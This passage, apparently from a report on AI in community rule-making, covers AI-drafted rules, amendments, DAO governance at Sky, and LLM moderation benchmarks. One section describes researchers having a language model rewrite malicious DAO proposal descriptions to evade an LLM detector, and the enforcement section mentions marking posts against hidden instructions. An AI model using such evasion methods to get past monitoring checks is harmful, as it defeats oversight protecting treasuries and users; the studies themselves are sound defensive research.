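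Critics have mostly attacked the goal rather than the measurements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several of them. Volpe argues that Habermas never made consensus the purpose of discussion, and that a machine built to maximise agreement may undermine people's own reasoning. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of target, training data and voting method each build in a view of what deliberation is for. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the system infers people's preferences rather than asking for them, and that different instructions could make it map disagreement instead.

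The objection to consensus seems right for rule-writing, because a statement that everyone supports may be too vague to apply. "We welcome members' own work but not spam" might win the whole forum's support, but it wouldn't settle whether the free tutorial is allowed. Participants in the experiments never had to live under their statements, so vague wording had no consequences for them. *Habermolt* (2026) cites an alternative by Fish and colleagues, who select several statements that together represent opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. A forum could do the same with drafts, selecting one compromise and the best version of the rule that each side would write for itself.

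### Choices hidden in a draft

A drafter can steer a rule without arguing for anything, by choosing its definitions and defaults. Definitions determine which cases the rule covers, and defaults determine what happens when nobody acts or nobody is sure. *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, a 2023 Schneier on Security article by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, gives the example of a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Many privacy advocates liked the bill, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and hoped to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. Schneier and Sanders feared that AI would make this kind of influence possible on a large scale, by searching for the smallest change in wording that helps a client and that readers will overlook. They presented this only as a possibility.

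On a forum, the interested party might be a moderator who sells courses. But a draft can be biased even when nobody has such a motive. A short request leaves many questions open, and the model often answers them with whatever is usual in the rules it learned from. Ryan Calo, a law professor whom McQue interviewed, expects AI drafts to conform to past laws for this reason.

Suppose the forum wants a full text to go under its three words, "No self-promotion". A moderator asks a language model for "a clear and fair rule" and gets an answer like this invented one:

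> Members may not promote products, services or websites from which they earn money. Established members may occasionally share their own work when it is relevant to the discussion. If it is unclear whether a post is promotional, moderators will remove it, and the author may ask them to restore it.

It reads well, and most members would probably vote for it. It also makes three choices that nobody asked for. It defines promotion by money, so a member may advertise anything she gives away. It exempts established members, without saying who they are. And it makes removal the default in doubtful cases. One test post exposes each choice:

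| Test post | Under the draft | Hidden choice | Under the opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member plugs her unpaid podcast in ten threads in one day | Stays | Promotion means earning money | Removed |
| Someone who joined last week links once, in a relevant thread, to a course he sells | Removed, though a ten-year member's identical post stays | Only established members get an exemption | Stays |
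| A member praises a book without saying whether she knows the author | Removed | Doubt counts against the author | Stays |

The default for unclear posts may matter more than the definition of an advertisement. Suppose 60 posts a month are unclear and 20 of them are advertisements. Under the draft, moderators remove all 60, including 40 innocent ones. If they restore a quarter of those 40 on request, 30 innocent posts stay deleted. Under the opposite default, all 60 stay up, including the 20 advertisements. Members could reasonably prefer either default, but the moderator did not raise the question in the request.

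To find such choices, the moderators can ask for several drafts and apply each to the same test posts. Where two drafts lead to different rulings, someone has to choose between them. This won't reveal assumptions that all the drafts share, as drafts from one model may well do. So members should supply some of the test posts, particularly members who expect to lose under the rule. It also helps to replace each phrase by hand with an alternative, such as "any member" for "established members", and see which rulings change.

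Members should say how they want the test posts decided before they read any draft, because a draft may influence them. Experiments on AI writing aids have had mixed results. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), about 1,500 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Those who used it argued for that side more often, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), an assistant that suggested messages during divisive political conversations improved the conversations without changing anyone's policy positions.

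The most likely explanation is that the first assistant pushed an opinion and the second only helped people express their own. Both studies used models that are now old. A drafting assistant could do either, depending on the request, and the person using it may not notice which it is doing. If the moderator who worked with the AI also presents the draft to members, a second moderator who has not used the AI should write the case against the draft.

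Offering only one draft is another way to steer the vote. Suppose 100 members vote, and 70 prefer the draft above to no new rule, but 60 of the 100 would rather have a version that lets any member share her work once a month. If only the first draft is on the ballot, it passes by 70 to 30, even though the other version would have beaten it by 60 to 40. With an AI, a second draft takes almost no time, so moderators can no longer say that writing one takes too long.

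### Checking the text

Test posts show whether a rule does what members want, but they are less good at finding plain drafting errors. The most recent evidence on such errors comes from the US Congress. Representatives' staff and outside groups have begun sending AI-written bills to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn policy ideas into legal text. *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's interviews with eight current and former officials. One person who had advised the office said that its lawyers spend more time fixing such bills than they would spend writing them from scratch.

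AI's drafting mistakes are small but can change what a law does. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* lists wrong terms and incorrect citations of earlier statutes. Sometimes a draft defines "state" as only the 50 states, which would exclude Washington, DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. Wade Ballou, who led the House Office of the Legislative Counsel until 2024, said that AI would miss the difference between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. For someone taxed at 22%, a $1,000 deduction is worth $220, while a $1,000 credit is worth up to $1,000.

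This evidence is all testimony. Nobody seems to have counted the errors or timed the repairs, and the comparison with fresh drafting comes from one anonymous source. The office was also under strain for other reasons. Its lawyers' average experience has fallen by 22% since the Congress of 2019–2020, and according to Gizmodo's *It’s Absolutely Terrifying*, requests for legislation in 2025 were 72% higher than two years earlier. The people sending the bills mostly used general chatbots and often had little drafting skill. Still, the evidence shows that unreviewed AI text can move work from the person who wants a rule to the person who has to make it usable.

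Checking a draft is easier for a forum, whose whole rulebook may fill two pages. The moderators can put all of it in the prompt and check every cross-reference by eye. But a forum has no office of lawyers, so an error that the House would catch could go straight to a vote. Defined terms need the most care because their scope can be unclear, as in the "state" mistake. If the self-promotion rule applies to "members", readers may not know whether that includes moderators or companies with an official account.

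Some checks are better done with simpler software. The House office has a tool, the Comparative Print Suite, that shows how a bill would change existing law. When it can't determine where a change belongs, it returns an error instead of guessing. A volunteer could write a short program for the forum to check that every rule number cited in a draft exists. Language models are more useful for suggesting loopholes, because a person can verify each suggestion. Stokel-Walker describes an AI tool, made by a member of the public in Estonia, that found a flaw in gambling legislation. The flaw was costing the state about €2 million a month in lost tax.

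### Disclosing the AI's part

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that stops the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, had asked ChatGPT to write it and submitted the text unchanged. He revealed this to his 35 colleagues only after the ordinance had become law. He told the Associated Press he believed the proposal would never have reached a vote if they had known earlier.

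Rosário had a point, because the ordinance would protect residents equally well whoever had written it, and rejecting it because AI wrote it would have harmed them out of prejudice. But his silence took away his colleagues' reason to check the text, since people voting on a rule also use authorship to decide how closely to read. They can usually assume that a human drafter has thought about each clause and can defend it, but possibly nobody has done so for an AI draft. Politico's sources said that congressional staff who draft with AI no longer learn the subject of their bills as deeply, so the person presenting a text may understand it little better than the people voting on it.

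Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies the UK parliament, told Stokel-Walker that there should be clarity about "what will be declared when and how". In a community, a label such as "AI-assisted" would soon appear on everything and mean little. A useful notice lists the model, the prompt, the drafts the moderators rejected, the changes people made, and a person who will answer questions about every clause. The prompt is the most revealing part. "Write a clear and fair rule" and "Write a rule that stops newcomers advertising" could produce similar texts, but members would be much more suspicious of a rule written from the second prompt.

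Moderators need to publish the notice with the draft, before the discussion starts. If they add it on the day of the vote, members have a reason to distrust the text but no time to examine it.

### Ratifying the rule

Members can vote on the hidden choices before they vote on the text. For the draft above, they would first vote on whether unpaid work can count as promotion, whether newcomers should get the same exemption as established members, and whether doubtful posts should stay up. The moderators, with or without the AI, then revise the draft to match the results and run the test posts again. Members still need a final vote to adopt or reject the revised draft, because almost nobody may like the combination even if each choice won a majority.

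Schneier and Sanders recommend that legislatures pass narrower bills and leave more time between an amendment and the vote, because a clause added late to a long bill is easy to miss. A forum can do the same by voting on one rule at a time and waiting a week after the last edit before it votes. The wait matters more when an AI edits the rule, because it can rewrite the whole rule in seconds when asked only for a small correction. Moderators should use ordinary software to compare the old and new versions and publish the marked-up result, so that every change is visible.

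The ballot should print the rule itself, with the test posts and their rulings underneath, rather than an AI's explanation of it. Members will have to obey the text, and a three-sentence rule hardly needs a summary. AI summaries can also be inaccurate. According to Legis1, the director of the US Congressional Research Service, which summarises bills for Congress, told a House committee in June 2026 that under 3% of 3,000 AI-generated bill summaries had met the service's accuracy standards. Those standards may be stricter than a forum needs, and a federal bill is much harder to summarise than a paragraph about advertising.

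On many subreddits, moderators adopt rules without a vote. They can still publish the draft, the notice and the test posts a week in advance and answer objections in public. That week is the members' only chance to find a choice hidden in the draft before moderators start removing posts because of it.

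## Amending the existing rules

A small edit to an existing rule can do more than its author intended, because other rules may rely on the same words. Suppose the forum defines an "established member" as anyone who joined at least a year ago. The definition was written for the self-promotion rule, but members later reused it in the rules on who may vote and who may become a moderator. A member then asks to let newcomers share their tutorials sooner. The shortest edit changes "a year" to "three months", and a language model may well suggest it. If 900 members meet the old definition and 1,400 meet the new one, the edit also adds 500 voters.

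A community can catch such side effects by following the same steps in the same order for every amendment. It lists the clauses that the edit affects, compares the old and new text line by line, checks how past cases would be decided under the new text, separates unrelated changes, votes, and waits before the new text takes effect.

### Finding the affected clauses

Searching the rulebook for "established member" misses clauses that rely on the same idea in other words, such as one that lets "regulars" pin posts. A language model can help find these. The moderators give it the whole rulebook and the edit, and ask for each clause that might now apply differently, with an example of a person or post it would affect. They can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, but a clause the model overlooks is harder to notice, so a moderator should also read the rulebook if it is short enough.

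The line-by-line comparison is meant only to show that nobody, including the AI, changed anything else. In this example it would show one altered phrase but nothing about the 500 voters.

### Replaying past cases

The moderators can test an amendment by applying the new wording to posts they have already ruled on. Six months of the forum's posts come to 12,000, more than any volunteer would judge twice, but a language model can judge them all once with the old rule in the prompt and once with the new one. The posts whose ruling changes show the amendment's effect.

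Some rulings will change by chance, and the moderators can estimate how many by having the AI rule on the same posts twice under the old text. If 60 rulings differ between those two runs, and 300 differ between the old and new texts, the amendment probably accounts for about 240 of the 300. Repeating those 300 rulings a few times under each text will separate most of the changes caused by the amendment from those caused by chance. Eight moderators can then read all 300 posts, fewer than 40 each. They might find 200 tutorials that members wanted to allow and 40 advertisements from accounts a few months old.

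A replay reflects the model's interpretation of the rule rather than the forum's if the model's rulings under the old text don't match the moderators' original decisions. It also can't include posts that members never wrote because the old rule forbade them, so it tends to understate the effect of relaxing a rule.

A community can test an amendment to a voting rule by replaying past votes under it. If the amendment would add 500 voters, and every vote last year had a margin of less than 500, the new voters could have reversed any of them.

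### How Sky edits its rulebook

Sky, called MakerDAO until August 2024, is a DAO that issues digital tokens meant to be worth one US dollar each. Most weeks, holders of its SKY token vote on edits to its rulebook, the Atlas. Each set of edits is a pull request, a proposed change that voters can compare with the current text line by line.

Errors still get into the rules. Sky (2025) asked voters in July to correct a mistake that an earlier proposal had introduced, and Sky (2026) asked them in May to fix a wrong identifier, an outdated citation and some inconsistent names for an office. Such mistakes are trivial for a person who knows what the text meant, but they matter more when a program follows the identifier.

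Contradictions between documents are a bigger problem. In *Maker Atlas Immutable Alignment Artifact*, Sky's founder, Rune Christensen, writing as rune (2023), described the Atlas as the foundation for more detailed documents called Scopes, but specified that the Scopes prevail where the two conflict because they are generally more up to date. A language model given only the Atlas would confidently apply clauses that the Scopes had overridden. Any community with more than one rules document needs to state in the prompt which one prevails.

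The weekly votes also combine unrelated changes. Sky's *Atlas Edit Weekly Cycle Proposal* (2026) of 30 March put ten edits into one yes-or-no vote lasting three days. One edit corrected punctuation. Another raised the limit on deposits into one investment to 500 million USDC, a dollar token issued by a separate company, Circle. Two assigned emergency powers under titles that began with "Update" and could be mistaken for routine changes. These edits may only have renamed offices that already held the powers, but voters could not tell from the titles. In September, a single vote authorised grants to two foundations and put two documents into the past tense.

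Bundling several changes into one vote lets a clause pass that most voters oppose. Suppose 100 forum members vote on a package that allows free tutorials and also lets moderators suspend people without notice. Fifty-five members oppose the suspension clause, but 30 of them want the tutorials enough to vote yes. The package passes by 75 to 25, although the suspension clause would have lost by 55 to 45 on its own.

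Voting on every edit separately has a drawback too. Sky (2026) recorded five of these votes between 17 August and 21 September, with 31 edits in total, and few people would study 31 ballots in five weeks. Many city councils vote on routine items together and let any member pull one out for a separate vote. A forum could do the same, and an AI could do a first sort of the edits. The replay can then test the sorting without relying on titles, because an edit that changes the outcome of any past case isn't housekeeping.

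Sky does require a minimum level of support. To pass, the March proposal needed more yes votes than no votes and at least 480 million SKY in favour. Sky's *Atlas Edit Weekly Cycle Proposal* (2025) of 5 May had an equivalent minimum of 20,000 MKR, the older voting token, at Sky's conversion rate of 24,000 SKY to one MKR. All five proposals in August and September 2026 passed, with 13 to 15 times the minimum. The requirement stops an edit from passing when hardly anyone votes, but it doesn't show whether voters read the edit. Meeting it isn't very expensive, either. The Block's *Sky co-founder Rune Christensen resigns from foundation board, stays on as advisor* (2026) reports that a group of investors agreed to buy about 3.23 billion SKY for $103 million. At that price, 480 million SKY costs about $15 million, although a buyer would still have to outvote any opposition.

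None of this shows that AI was used. The facilitators who run Sky's votes credited the March edits to a delegate called Cloaky and did not mention AI. The frequent use of the word "Agent" in the Atlas isn't evidence of AI either, because in Atlas Axis' *Agent Launch Atlas Edit Proposal*, an Agent is a unit of the organisation with its own token and rules. Cloaky may have used a language model, as anyone who writes rules now may, but claims that AI tools maintain the Atlas, or soon will, need better evidence than these votes provide. At Spark, a project that operates under the Atlas, a risk council and a facilitator check proposals against the Atlas before the vote. A sensible first use of AI would be to list the affected clauses for them.

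### Emergencies and waiting periods

In February 2025 Sky changed its rules much faster. Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* describes a proposal that abolished a 5% fee on withdrawing MKR, let holders borrow far more against it, and raised the interest on those loans from 12% to 20%. Christensen said the changes were necessary to stop a group of investors from taking over Sky's governance. PaperImperium, the pseudonymous participant he accused of working with them, called it an ordinary policy dispute and said Christensen had moved his own loans to Sky, "where his collateral can vote".

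Voters had little chance to find out who was right. Critics complained that the proposal came with minimal explanation, and people were still arguing about its purpose after it took effect. Voters needed to know who would borrow under the new terms and who would bear the loss if the token's price fell.

That kind of question became urgent in November 2026, when Christensen acknowledged that his company's borrowing was one reason holders of another Sky token could not withdraw their money. The loans came from a different pool, and The Block does not trace them to the 2025 vote. But they show why voters need time to ask about large loans that insiders secure with voting tokens.

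A fast vote is sometimes justified, because giving a week's notice of a defence against a real takeover also gives the attackers a week to respond. A community can allow emergency votes but limit what they may do. An emergency vote could, for example, freeze withdrawals or new posts by a suspicious group of accounts, with the freeze lapsing after 14 days unless an ordinary vote confirms it. It should not grant new permissions, because loans that people took out under a new rule, for instance, would remain after the rule lapsed. AI makes these limits more important, because the time it took to write a complicated amendment used to delay the vote.

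*Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the timelock that many DAOs use for ordinary amendments, which holds a change for a fixed period after the vote before its code runs. Sky also has a timelock, with exceptions. In August 2026, one item in a bundle of six was to "standardize" the language of those exceptions. An edit like that deserves its own vote, because a loosely worded exception can let changes skip the delay.

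A longer wait helps if more people read the text. Suppose each careful reader has a 5% chance of spotting a particular error, independently of the others. Ten readers will catch it about 40% of the time, and forty about 87%. The forum also needs a way to act on what they find, such as a rule that any 20 members can force a second vote before the new text takes effect. The amendment should specify that moderators will judge older posts under the old text. An AI that enforces the rules then needs to receive the version in force when the member wrote the post.

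### When the code differs from the description

Members of a DAO vote on a description in plain language, but the attached code determines what happens. Writing that code takes expertise, which discourages many members from proposing anything. *AgentDAO* (Ao, Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents a system that writes the code for them.

A member might ask to raise the limit on how much of a token a lending service accepts. Language models pick out the action, the token and the amount, and express the request in DAOLang, a small formal language that Ao and colleagues designed for such proposals. Fixed rules then translate most DAOLang programs into blockchain transactions. The system tests the transactions on a simulated blockchain and rewrites the program if something goes wrong.

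Ao and colleagues tested it on 155 past proposals from Compound, a lending service. The system produced identical transactions for 102 proposals and transactions with the same effect for another 37, a success rate of just under 90%. When they removed the part that writes DAOLang, success fell to 12%, so confining the model to a small vocabulary was essential. Four of the 16 failures had effects similar to the intended ones, and a hurried reviewer could easily miss such errors.

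The test used GPT-4o, which is now old, and a current model would probably do better. But many of the failures came from ambiguous requests, which even a better model can't resolve without clarification. At the test's failure rate, a DAO that passed one such proposal a week would get about five wrong ones a year unless someone checked them. AgentDAO also lets people propose code they can't read, so both proposers and voters have to rely on the description.

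Some proposers have exploited voters' reliance on descriptions by describing something routine and attaching code that moves funds or hands over control. Cai and colleagues found that mismatches between description and code were central to 26 of the 33 attacks on DAOs documented since 2016, with losses of about $201 million.

They built a detector that checks proposals before the vote ends. It simulates each proposal on a copy of the blockchain as it stood just after the proposal was submitted, and records every action the code takes. For each action, a language model must quote the passage in the proposal's description that covers it. If the action is risky, such as a transfer of funds, the passage must include an address, an amount or a named operation. The detector flags any proposal with an action that has no such passage.

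On 3,864 proposals that two experts had labelled, the detector found 98.3% of the mismatches, and 81.7% of its flags were correct. The set contained 893 real mismatches, so the detector missed about 15 and raised about 200 false alarms. Cai and colleagues accept the false alarms because they want people to review every flag and because a missed attack can empty a treasury.

They then scanned 10,190 proposals that DAOs had already carried out. The detector flagged 671, and manual review confirmed 544 mismatches. Of these, 69 were malicious and 475 were careless, often because the proposer had written almost nothing. Mismatches made up 23% of the labelled proposals, but the detector flagged under 7% of those in the scan. This may be because the collections differ, but the detector may also miss more in ordinary use than the 98.3% suggests.

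Carelessness causes most mismatches, so a DAO could prevent many of them by requiring proposers to list every action and by publishing an independent simulation before the vote. On Tally, a widely used voting site, the proposer supplies any simulated result. The invented forum has the same problem on a small scale whenever members vote for a rule and a moderator then edits the word filter to match. The moderator could run last month's posts through the new filter and publish what it would block, which takes a few minutes.

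### Whether an AI should vote

An AI might seem a good candidate for a vote of its own if it can read a proposal and its code more thoroughly than most members. Turnout in DAOs often falls below 10%, and a few large holders decide many of the results. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested how an agent built on gpt-4o-mini would vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The agent read each proposal, the forum discussion, the votes so far and market data, then chose an option. Its choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with an average of 76.6% for people who had voted at least five times.

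The agent had information that a voter could not have had. Its market data ran from three days before the vote to three days after, and it could see how the voting had gone. When Capponi and colleagues withheld the discussion and the votes, the agent did only slightly worse, still matching 91.7% of results. That comparison covers all the proposals together, so it doesn't show how much the votes helped in close contests. It also can't rule out that the model had seen some of the results in training.

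The more serious problem is that most of the votes were easy to predict. In the median proposal, the winning option had 99% of the voting power. Three-quarters of the proposals offered two options and called for a change, and the agent matched the result on 99% of these. When a two-option proposal did not call for a change, the agent matched the result only 64% of the time. Agreement fell to 54% on the 156 proposals where the winning option had no more than 60% of the voting power, and a vote matters most in close contests like these.

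Agreement with the winners is a poor test of a voter. A member who always votes against the majority because its policies harm her is using her vote properly, yet she would score zero. Capponi and colleagues also checked whether token prices rose after the decisions that the agent supported. For two-option proposals calling for a change, prices rose in 45.9% of cases, compared with 45.7% for the decisions the DAOs actually made. Such similar results are expected when the two sets of decisions are nearly the same, and they are no reason to think the agent judged better.

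Letting AI agents vote for absent members would add a new risk. Suppose 100 forum members vote 60 to 40 against an amendment, and another 100 leave their votes to agents running on the same model. If the model is biased towards the amendment, all 100 agents may vote for it and carry it by 140 to 60, so that one model's bias reverses the result among members who voted themselves.

An AI should therefore not vote on the rules. It can still help voters by telling them which clauses affect them or by drafting the strongest case against a proposal. A prediction like DAO-AI's might also be useful as a warning. If the agent predicts an easy win but the vote is close, members have probably noticed something that isn't obvious from the proposal's text.

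### The prompt and the model are part of the rules

When an AI enforces a rule, the ruling depends on the rule's text, the rest of the prompt and the model. Suppose the forum's members have voted that doubtful posts should stay up. A moderator who finds the AI too lenient adds one line to the prompt: "If you are unsure, answer yes." The published rule hasn't changed, but the AI now flags doubtful posts for removal, which reverses the members' decision.

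Cai and colleagues ran several combinations of prompt and model on the same 144 proposals, so their results provide unusually clear evidence of how much these choices matter. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Task in the prompt | Model | Mismatches found, out of 88 | Accurate proposals wrongly flagged, out of 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the code does anything hidden | GPT-4o | 41 | 26 |
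| Quote a passage for each action | GPT-4o | 73 | 14 |
| Quote a passage, with stricter proof for risky actions | GPT-4o | 88 | 23 |
| Quote a passage for each action | GPT-5 | 87 | 56 |
| Quote a passage for each action | GPT-5.6 | 81 | 25 |

Rewriting the prompt more than doubled the number of mismatches that GPT-4o found. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o under the same prompt, it flagged 143 of the 144 proposals, including every accurate one. A DAO that made this upgrade without changing its policy of reviewing flagged proposals would have had to review almost every proposal. Spotting mismatches is a different task from judging forum posts, so the size of the effect may differ there, but the reason for treating such changes as amendments still applies.

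Changing the prompt or the model should therefore require the same consent as changing the rule. If members vote on the rules, they should vote on these changes too. On a subreddit where the moderators set the rules, they should decide together and announce the result, rather than leave the decision to whoever manages the bot. Each decision should specify the full prompt, the model's name and version, and settings such as the temperature.

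A new prompt may need a vote, even though communities don't vote whenever a new moderator reads a rule differently, because the prompt affects every ruling at once. A new moderator is only one of eight, and members can ask her to explain herself. Some edits don't need a vote. If rerunning past cases with a corrected prompt changes no more rulings than rerunning them with the old prompt does, the moderators can treat the correction as routine and just notify members.

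Model versions are harder to control. Cai and colleagues could fix dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but found no published dated versions of the six newer models they tested. A forum that adopts one of those can't be sure it is still using the model it approved, so it needs to keep testing for shifts in the model's rulings. It should also decide in advance what happens if the provider withdraws the model. The safest default is for moderators to make every ruling until members approve a replacement.

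Publishing the prompt also helps people who want to get around it. Cai and colleagues measured this by having a language model rewrite the descriptions of malicious proposals to evade their detector. About 20% of attempts succeeded when the attacker knew only the general method, and about 30% when it had the exact prompt. Given that risk, a DAO with a large treasury might reasonably show its full prompt only to reviewers whom members elect. For a forum rule about advertising, letting members read the instructions used to decide whether their posts stay up matters more than blocking a few more clever advertisements.

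## Applying rules to everyday posts and actions

Once members ratify a rule, someone has to apply it to every post, which means 2,000 rulings a month on the example forum. Under policy-as-prompt, a language model makes these rulings from the text of the rule. This appeals to moderators because they can change what the AI enforces by editing a sentence. Older moderation systems learned from labelled examples, so a new rule could mean collecting new examples and retraining. OpenAI has released a model called gpt-oss-safeguard that takes a written policy and returns a label for each post with an explanation. Anyone can download it, so a community could run it on its own computers.

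### From rule text to action

A ruling on the forum's "No self-promotion" rule would go through five steps:

1. Rule text. A program puts the ratified wording into the prompt, with its definitions and exceptions.
2. Context. The program adds what a moderator would look at, such as the earlier posts in the thread.
3. Case. It adds the post itself, marked as material to judge, so that the model is less likely to obey any instructions hidden in it.
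4. Verdict. The model picks one of a few fixed answers, such as "breaks the rule", "does not break the rule" or "unsure", and quotes the words it relied on.
5. Action. An ordinary program reads the verdict and does whatever the moderators have chosen for that answer.

Whether a post is allowed can depend on its context. "I make these, link in my profile" looks like an advertisement, but moderators might allow it if the previous post asked where to buy a replacement knob.

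Separating the verdict from the action limits the damage a bad verdict can do. If the model can only return one of three verdicts, a cleverly worded post may cause it to return the wrong one but can't make it suspend somebody. The moderators can also switch from removing posts to reviewing them without changing the prompt.

Some rules don't suit this method. A limit of one post a week needs a program that counts posts, and other rules depend on judgment that the moderators never wrote down. In October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, a subreddit for open source software, barred projects that use AI and required "subjectively 3+" contributors, according to Help Net Security's *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (2026). When a member asked how the moderators would tell AI-built projects from those that only used AI to check for bugs, the moderator who had announced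 the rules replied that there was no "objective" way to implement the policy. A language model given that text would have to make up a standard, and posts would rarely contain the evidence needed to apply it.

### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit announced a wider release of Rules Hub on 5 August 2026. Moderators write rules in plain language, and a language model judges whether a post or comment breaks the intent of a rule. According to the announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, moderators choose which rules the tool enforces and whether it sends an offending post to the queue, filters it or removes it.

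The queue is the list of posts waiting for a moderator's attention. In Automod, Reddit's older enforcement program (not Discord's AutoMod), filtering a post hides it until a moderator reviews it. Removing a post takes it down without waiting for review.

Moderators can also test a rule on older posts before switching it on, and can read logs of why the tool acted, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). To find advertisements the tool would have missed, the example forum's moderators would also need to compare the posts it flagged with their own removals.

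Moderators from more than 700 communities tried Rules Hub over several months. In August, Reddit opened it to all new subreddits and planned a wider release for later in 2026. Reddit conceded that the tool could not yet replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. No one appears to have published error rates from the trial, and the number of participating communities doesn't measure how well the tool works.

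Some moderators doubt that Rules Hub works well enough. In the newsletter *Reddit mods*, Scott relays a discussion in which one moderator called Automod "load bearing" and said Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. Reddit's vice-president of community replied that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing Automod, but that moving communities over was still the goal. This is a second-hand account of one subreddit, and Scott doesn't list the other six rules. But the complaint is plausible, because communities also use Automod for checks that don't require interpreting a post's text, such as a minimum account age.

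Moderators also worry about being forced to switch. 9to5Mac took Reddit's plan to move "critical bots and moderator workflows" to its newer software as a hint that moderators would have to use the AI. Reddit's spokesperson told IBTimes UK that Rules Hub would be optional for new communities, and The Next Web reports that Reddit promised not to change existing enforcement until moderators have helped show that the replacements work. Reddit is also restricting outside programs' access to the site and moving bots onto its own developer platform. A subreddit that wants to choose its own model and write its own prompt will therefore depend on what that platform allows.

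A platform's tool can also contain rules of its own. Substack, which hosts newsletters, lets publishers enter their community standards and automatically hides replies that break them. It exempts paid subscribers, unless the publisher has deleted their comments before. That may make sense for a newsletter, but members of the example forum would probably object if paying a fee let someone advertise. Moderators should look for such exemptions before turning on a tool.

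### How well models apply local rules

Whether these tools can be trusted to remove posts depends on how often the model misreads the rules. Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this on Reddit in *PluRule*. They collected 13,371 comments that moderators had publicly said broke a rule, from 1,989 subreddits with 2,885 rules between them. They paired each with a comment from the same discussion that no moderator had acted on. For each comment, a model received the subreddit's description and all its rules, usually with some of the surrounding discussion. It had to pick the broken rule from a list that included "No rules broken".

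OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on its high reasoning setting, scored highest at 57.7%. Since half the comments were acceptable, always answering "No rules broken" would score 50%. The Qwen3-VL models, which anyone can download, scored between 37% and 52%.

The comparison with 50% is a little unfair to GPT-5.2, because a moderator who always answered "No rules broken" would never remove anything. GPT-5.2 named the exact rule for about 43% of the comments that broke one, far more than it would by guessing from a list of seven or eight rules. When Kachwala and colleagues counted violations twice as heavily as acceptable comments, GPT-5.2 scored about 53%, compared with 33% for always answering "No rules broken". For a community considering automatic removal, it is more worrying that GPT-5.2 found a violation in about 27% of the acceptable comments.

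Some of GPT-5.2's mistakes would not have changed whether a comment was removed. In a thread on r/santamonica about a hotel, one user told another "You must work for Dell" and added an insult about Dell. The correct answer was the subreddit's rule against calling people paid shills without proof, but GPT-5.2 chose "Respect other redditors" because of the insult. A moderator would have removed the comment under either rule, but the commenter would have received the wrong explanation and might have repeated the accusation more politely.

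Performance also depended on the kind of rule. GPT-5.2 scored 69% on civility and 63% on self-promotion, but only 44% on relevance and 43% on low-effort comments, which is worse than always answering "No rules broken". Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models learn widely shared standards in training and struggle with local ones. The pattern is weaker than that explanation implies, because across all 27 rule categories, only one model's scores had a statistically significant link to how common a category was.

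Communities differ even on common types of rules. Most subreddits treat self-promotion as spam, but those where artists show their work require it. Giving GPT-5.2 the full context of a comment, including the thread and images, raised its score by less than three percentage points, although the surrounding discussion should help a model tell such cases apart.

The test has flaws that could make models look worse than they are. The comments date from before March 2023, but Kachwala and colleagues matched them to the rules in force in November 2025, so models may have been given rules that did not exist when the moderator decided. Some "acceptable" comments may also be violations that moderators missed. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2, and Cai and colleagues were already using GPT-5.6 to check DAO proposals. Newer models may do better, but a community can't assume they have closed the gap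 until someone tests them on PluRule.

### When the AI edits instead of removing

An AI can also enforce a rule by rewriting the offending text. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which requires articles to present their subjects without bias. It first tested whether language models could identify biased edits. The models were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some flagged bias too often and others too rarely, so a community that changed models could go from enforcement that was too strict to enforcement that was too lenient.

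The models did better at rewriting. They removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but they also made many changes that the editors had not, including grammar corrections unrelated to neutrality. Crowd-workers paid to compare the versions still tended to rate the AI's rewrites as more neutral and more fluent than the editors'.

Those ratings don't show which version Wikipedia should prefer. The editors have to check every additional change against the article's sources, and a smoother sentence may have lost a qualification that someone added for a reason. A community that judged its AI by readers' reactions could conclude that the AI was outperforming the editors while it was adding to their work. On the forum, letting the AI suggest which words to delete would be safer than letting it rewrite a member's post.

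The study came out in May 2026, so its experiments must be older. Newer models may well have exceeded the 64%, but it is less clear that they have stopped making unnecessary edits, since more fluent writing can still include them.

### Giving the AI earlier decisions

Moderators use past decisions, as well as a rule's wording, to learn how their community understands the rule. A prompt can include these decisions as precedents. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested this in October 2026 with two models, Jev v1.13 and Laya v0.3. Both accept written instructions, as a language model does, but return a choice and a probability instead of text.

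For each PluRule comment, Mazzoni and Failla found the five most similar comments that moderators in the same subreddit had already dealt with, and gave the models these comments and the moderators' decisions. The table shows Jev's results as percentages, with GPT-5.2's published score for comparison.

| Comments tested | What the model received | All rulings correct | Broken rule correctly named | Acceptable comments left alone |
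|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | GPT-5.2: all rules | 55.0 | 40.9 | 69.2 |
| Full test set | Jev: all rules | 48.4 | 35.3 | 61.4 |
| Full test set | Jev: all rules and precedents | 53.6 | 43.9 | 63.2 |
| Full test set | Jev: precedents only | 58.3 | 26.5 | 90.0 |
| Six large communities | Jev: all rules | 52.7 | 37.1 | 68.3 |
| Six large communities | Jev: all rules and precedents | 65.1 | 62.3 | 67.8 |
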